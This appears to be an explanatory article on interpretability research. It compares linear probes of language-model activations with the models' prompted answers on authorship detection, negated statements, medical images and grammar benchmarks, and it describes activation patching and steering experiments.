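| Probe is inaccurate | The probe missed information that the model has | The model may lack the information |

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, because the model may hold it in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

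### Judging who wrote a text

Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam made this comparison in *Represented but misread*, using six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages (300), newspaper segments (103) and textbook summaries (238) were written by a human or an AI. The AI-written texts covered the same topics as the human ones. The students' chat messages had never been published, so no model could have seen them in training.

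Laubrock compared the probabilities of the answers "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. Laubrock then calculated sensitivity (d') from the share of human-AI pairs that this preference ranked correctly.

The probes separated the two classes well. Their median d' was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The typical probe thus ranked 83, 97 and more than 99 percent of human-AI pairs correctly. With shuffled labels, the probes did no better than chance.

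The models' answers were often close to chance, and many were below it. On the newspaper segments, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01, meaning it leaned more towards "AI" for the AI text than for the human text in only 24 percent of pairs. Features typical of AI texts must have pushed its answers towards "human", since a general bias towards "human" would not change the order of the texts. In the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI's.

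A person reading the answers would rarely have noticed the reversal. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts.

The probes also did not have to rely on anything the models had computed. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. The models therefore had enough information to identify the author, but they may never have computed a judgment about authorship for their answers to express.

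Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt before and after post-training, d' fell by 0.34 (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two.

The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Across three wordings, d' fell by 0.29 on average, and it fell in 39 of 54 comparisons. Six individual decreases with the original prompt remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but three of them did not hold under another wording. For example, OLMo 2's d' on the textbook summaries fell by 0.32 with the original prompt but rose by 0.18 with a paraphrase. The average decline is therefore better supported than the result for any one model and text type.

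### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Because the authorship texts can't be shared, Laubrock repeated the comparison with public sets of true and false statements. One set consisted of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training, but the answers of several base models did not. In the table, the authorship figures are averages over the three text types, and 4.54 is the highest d' possible for the negated statements.

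| Model | Authorship, base | Authorship, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | −0.52 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 | −0.02 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.16 | −0.61 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

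Post-training greatly improved the answers of the four models that had judged negated statements poorly. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models because their base versions assigned little probability to "True" and "False".

On a set of statements about miscellaneous facts, by contrast, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of 1.79, not far below its probe's 2.15, and post-training raised their d' only to 1.84. The probe also made mistakes, so the model's errors more likely came from missing knowledge than from a failure to use knowledge it had.

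Two probes trained to detect truth in the same model can also give opposite results if their training examples differ. When Laubrock trained a probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones, the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, with d' values of −1.28 and −1.43. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, regardless of whether the sentence says they do.

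### Adding 2,000 labelled examples

The data used to fine-tune OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but a search found none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This suggested that post-training helps when it includes examples of the relevant judgment. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added authorship judgments about German news articles. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

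| Test texts | No judgments added | Random labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles held back from training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but made its answers on chats worse than chance. A probe trained on the chats still worked almost as well as it did in the base model, with a d' of 1.32 compared with 1.42. The training had therefore changed the answers without removing the information the probe used.

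Laubrock suspected that the models were judging chats by the signs of AI writing in news. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news ranked the chats in reverse, with a d' of −0.44. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only the words also ranked the chats in reverse, so the signs of AI writing differ between news and chats. But their scores matched the answers less closely than the probe's did, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were using information already present in the base model's activations.

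This experiment shows that a small set of examples can improve or reverse a model's judgments. It does not explain why the developers' own post-training made authorship judgments worse, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not have the same effect.

### Probes on medical images

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) compared probes with answers on multiple-choice questions about medical images. For three models that process both images and text, written answers were correct 59.8 percent of the time on average across three datasets. Choosing the option the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy to 64.4 percent, and a probe reached 78.6 percent. The form of the answer therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between written answers and the probe.

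The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is getting the knowledge out of the models. But the comparison is uneven, because each probe learned from up to 1,000 labelled questions from the dataset it was tested on, while the models answered with no examples. A probe can use these labels to learn which answers are common for each kind of question.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced every image with a blank one and retrained the probes. On the dataset VQA-RAD, the probe for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision still scored 68.4 percent, about the same as the model's written answers with the real images (68.1 percent). The probe scored 76.0 percent with the real images, so it did use them, but much of its accuracy came from the questions and the labels.

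Many of the probes also did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. For the small model InternVL3-1B, a probe trained on a pathology dataset scored 82.2 percent on that dataset but 57.4 percent on SLAKE, which is mostly radiology questions. The model's written answers scored 75.7 percent on SLAKE, which suggests that the probe had not found general medical knowledge.

Fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer because the models then learn from labels too. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on all the training questions and trained the probes on 1,000 of them. The probes still did better than the models' written answers on SLAKE (84.7 versus 79.5 percent) and VQA-RAD (70.3 versus 59.5 percent), but the written answers did as well as the probes on the pathology questions.

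### Testing grammar without instructions

Because a probe needs no question, it can test a model's knowledge of language without also testing whether the model can follow instructions. In 2024, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues applied this idea to 59 models in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained probes on 208 datasets covering topics such as parts of speech, sentence structure and negation.

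To check that the probes measured something about the models, they used a control task that John Hewitt and Percy Liang had introduced in 2019. They trained each probe a second time on randomly assigned labels:

selectivity = score with real labels − score with random labels

A probe that scores 0.80 with real labels and 0.75 with random ones has a selectivity of only 0.05. It can learn almost any labels, so its high score is poor evidence that the model represents the feature being tested. Holmes found a reassuring average selectivity of 0.31, but measured it only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters. Larger models have more activations per token, which makes random labels easier to fit.

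Some results also depend on how the networks are built. BERT, with 110 million parameters, gave more reliable part-of-speech results for common words than Llama 2 with 70 billion. BERT processes the words on both sides of a token, while Llama 2 processes only those before it and so has less information about the token's role. Llama 2's lower score does not necessarily mean that it has learned less grammar. Holmes also uses only the last layer, although other research finds that sentence structure is usually easiest to recover from earlier layers.

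Waldis and colleagues compared their ranking of models on BLiMP's minimal pairs with a ranking based on prompted answers, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05. They take this as a reason to prefer probes. But most of the prompted results were worse than guessing, so they would probably not correlate with any good measure of grammar.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, made a more informative comparison. They measured BLiMP accuracy directly from sentence probabilities and asked whether probes for sentence structure could predict it. These probes try to recover a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. One of them looks for a transformation B of the activations h that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them:

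‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

In "The doctor praised the actor", "doctor" and "praised" should be at a squared distance of about 1, and "doctor" and "actor" at about 2, because both nouns are linked to the verb. The probe's score is the share of links it recovers correctly.

Across 32 models, none of the three probes significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy, and the best explained about 5 percent of the variation. Of the 13 areas of grammar tested separately, only agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to was significantly related to a syntax probe. The researchers doubt even this result because a control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning instead of sentence structure, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

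They also examined single items from four difficult tests. For agreement, they checked whether the probe had found the link between subject and verb, and whether the model had passed the same minimal pair. In three of the four tests, the two results disagreed on about 40 to 60 percent of items for most models. If the results are unrelated, and the probe succeeds with probability p and the model with probability q, the expected rate of disagreement is

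p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

This is 50 percent whenever either probability is 0.5, so the observed rates are close to what chance could produce.

These probes are therefore a poor substitute for testing how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether models use sentence structure, and their results don't rule out that they do. A model might recover a sentence's structure and still fail a pair because it hasn't learned a particular verb. Overall BLiMP scores also differed little between models, so there was little variation for the probes to predict.

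### Changing the internal states

A control task can reveal that a probe has learned something irrelevant, but not whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

*Represented but misread* used an intervention called activation patching. Laubrock ran the same prompt through a base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, the first stage of its post-training. Laubrock then replaced one model's activations with the other's in one layer, at selected tokens. If the answers shift towards those of the model that supplied the activations, the inserted activations carry at least part of the difference between the two models.

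The table shows Apertus's d' on the textbook summaries when Laubrock replaced activations in the middle layer, either at the text or at the question that followed it.

| Version giving the answers | No change | Text activations replaced | Question activations replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Replacing the activations at the text had little effect. When given the base version's activations at the question, the fine-tuned version judged about as well as the base version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed mainly how the model used the text to answer the question. However, the base version did much worse with the fine-tuned version's activations than the fine-tuned version did. A mixture of two networks can behave in ways that neither does alone, so its results should be interpreted cautiously.

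The results were less simple in earlier layers. In the lower half of Apertus, moving activations at the text into the base version carried over 22 to 46 percent of the difference. For the negated statements, moving only the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations at the statement into the base version at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore also changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, even though probes could identify the true ones almost perfectly both before and after.

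Laubrock also tried steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction. The direction was probe-like: the average difference between the activations for AI and human texts at the last token. In six of 17 authorship tests, pushing towards "AI" made the model favour "human" more strongly than most of 100 control directions did. The controls matter because a large enough push in almost any direction can change an answer. Even so, the result adds little independent evidence, because the last token's activations directly produce the answer. If a model already favours "human" for AI texts, pushing those activations towards "AI" will tend to reproduce that error.
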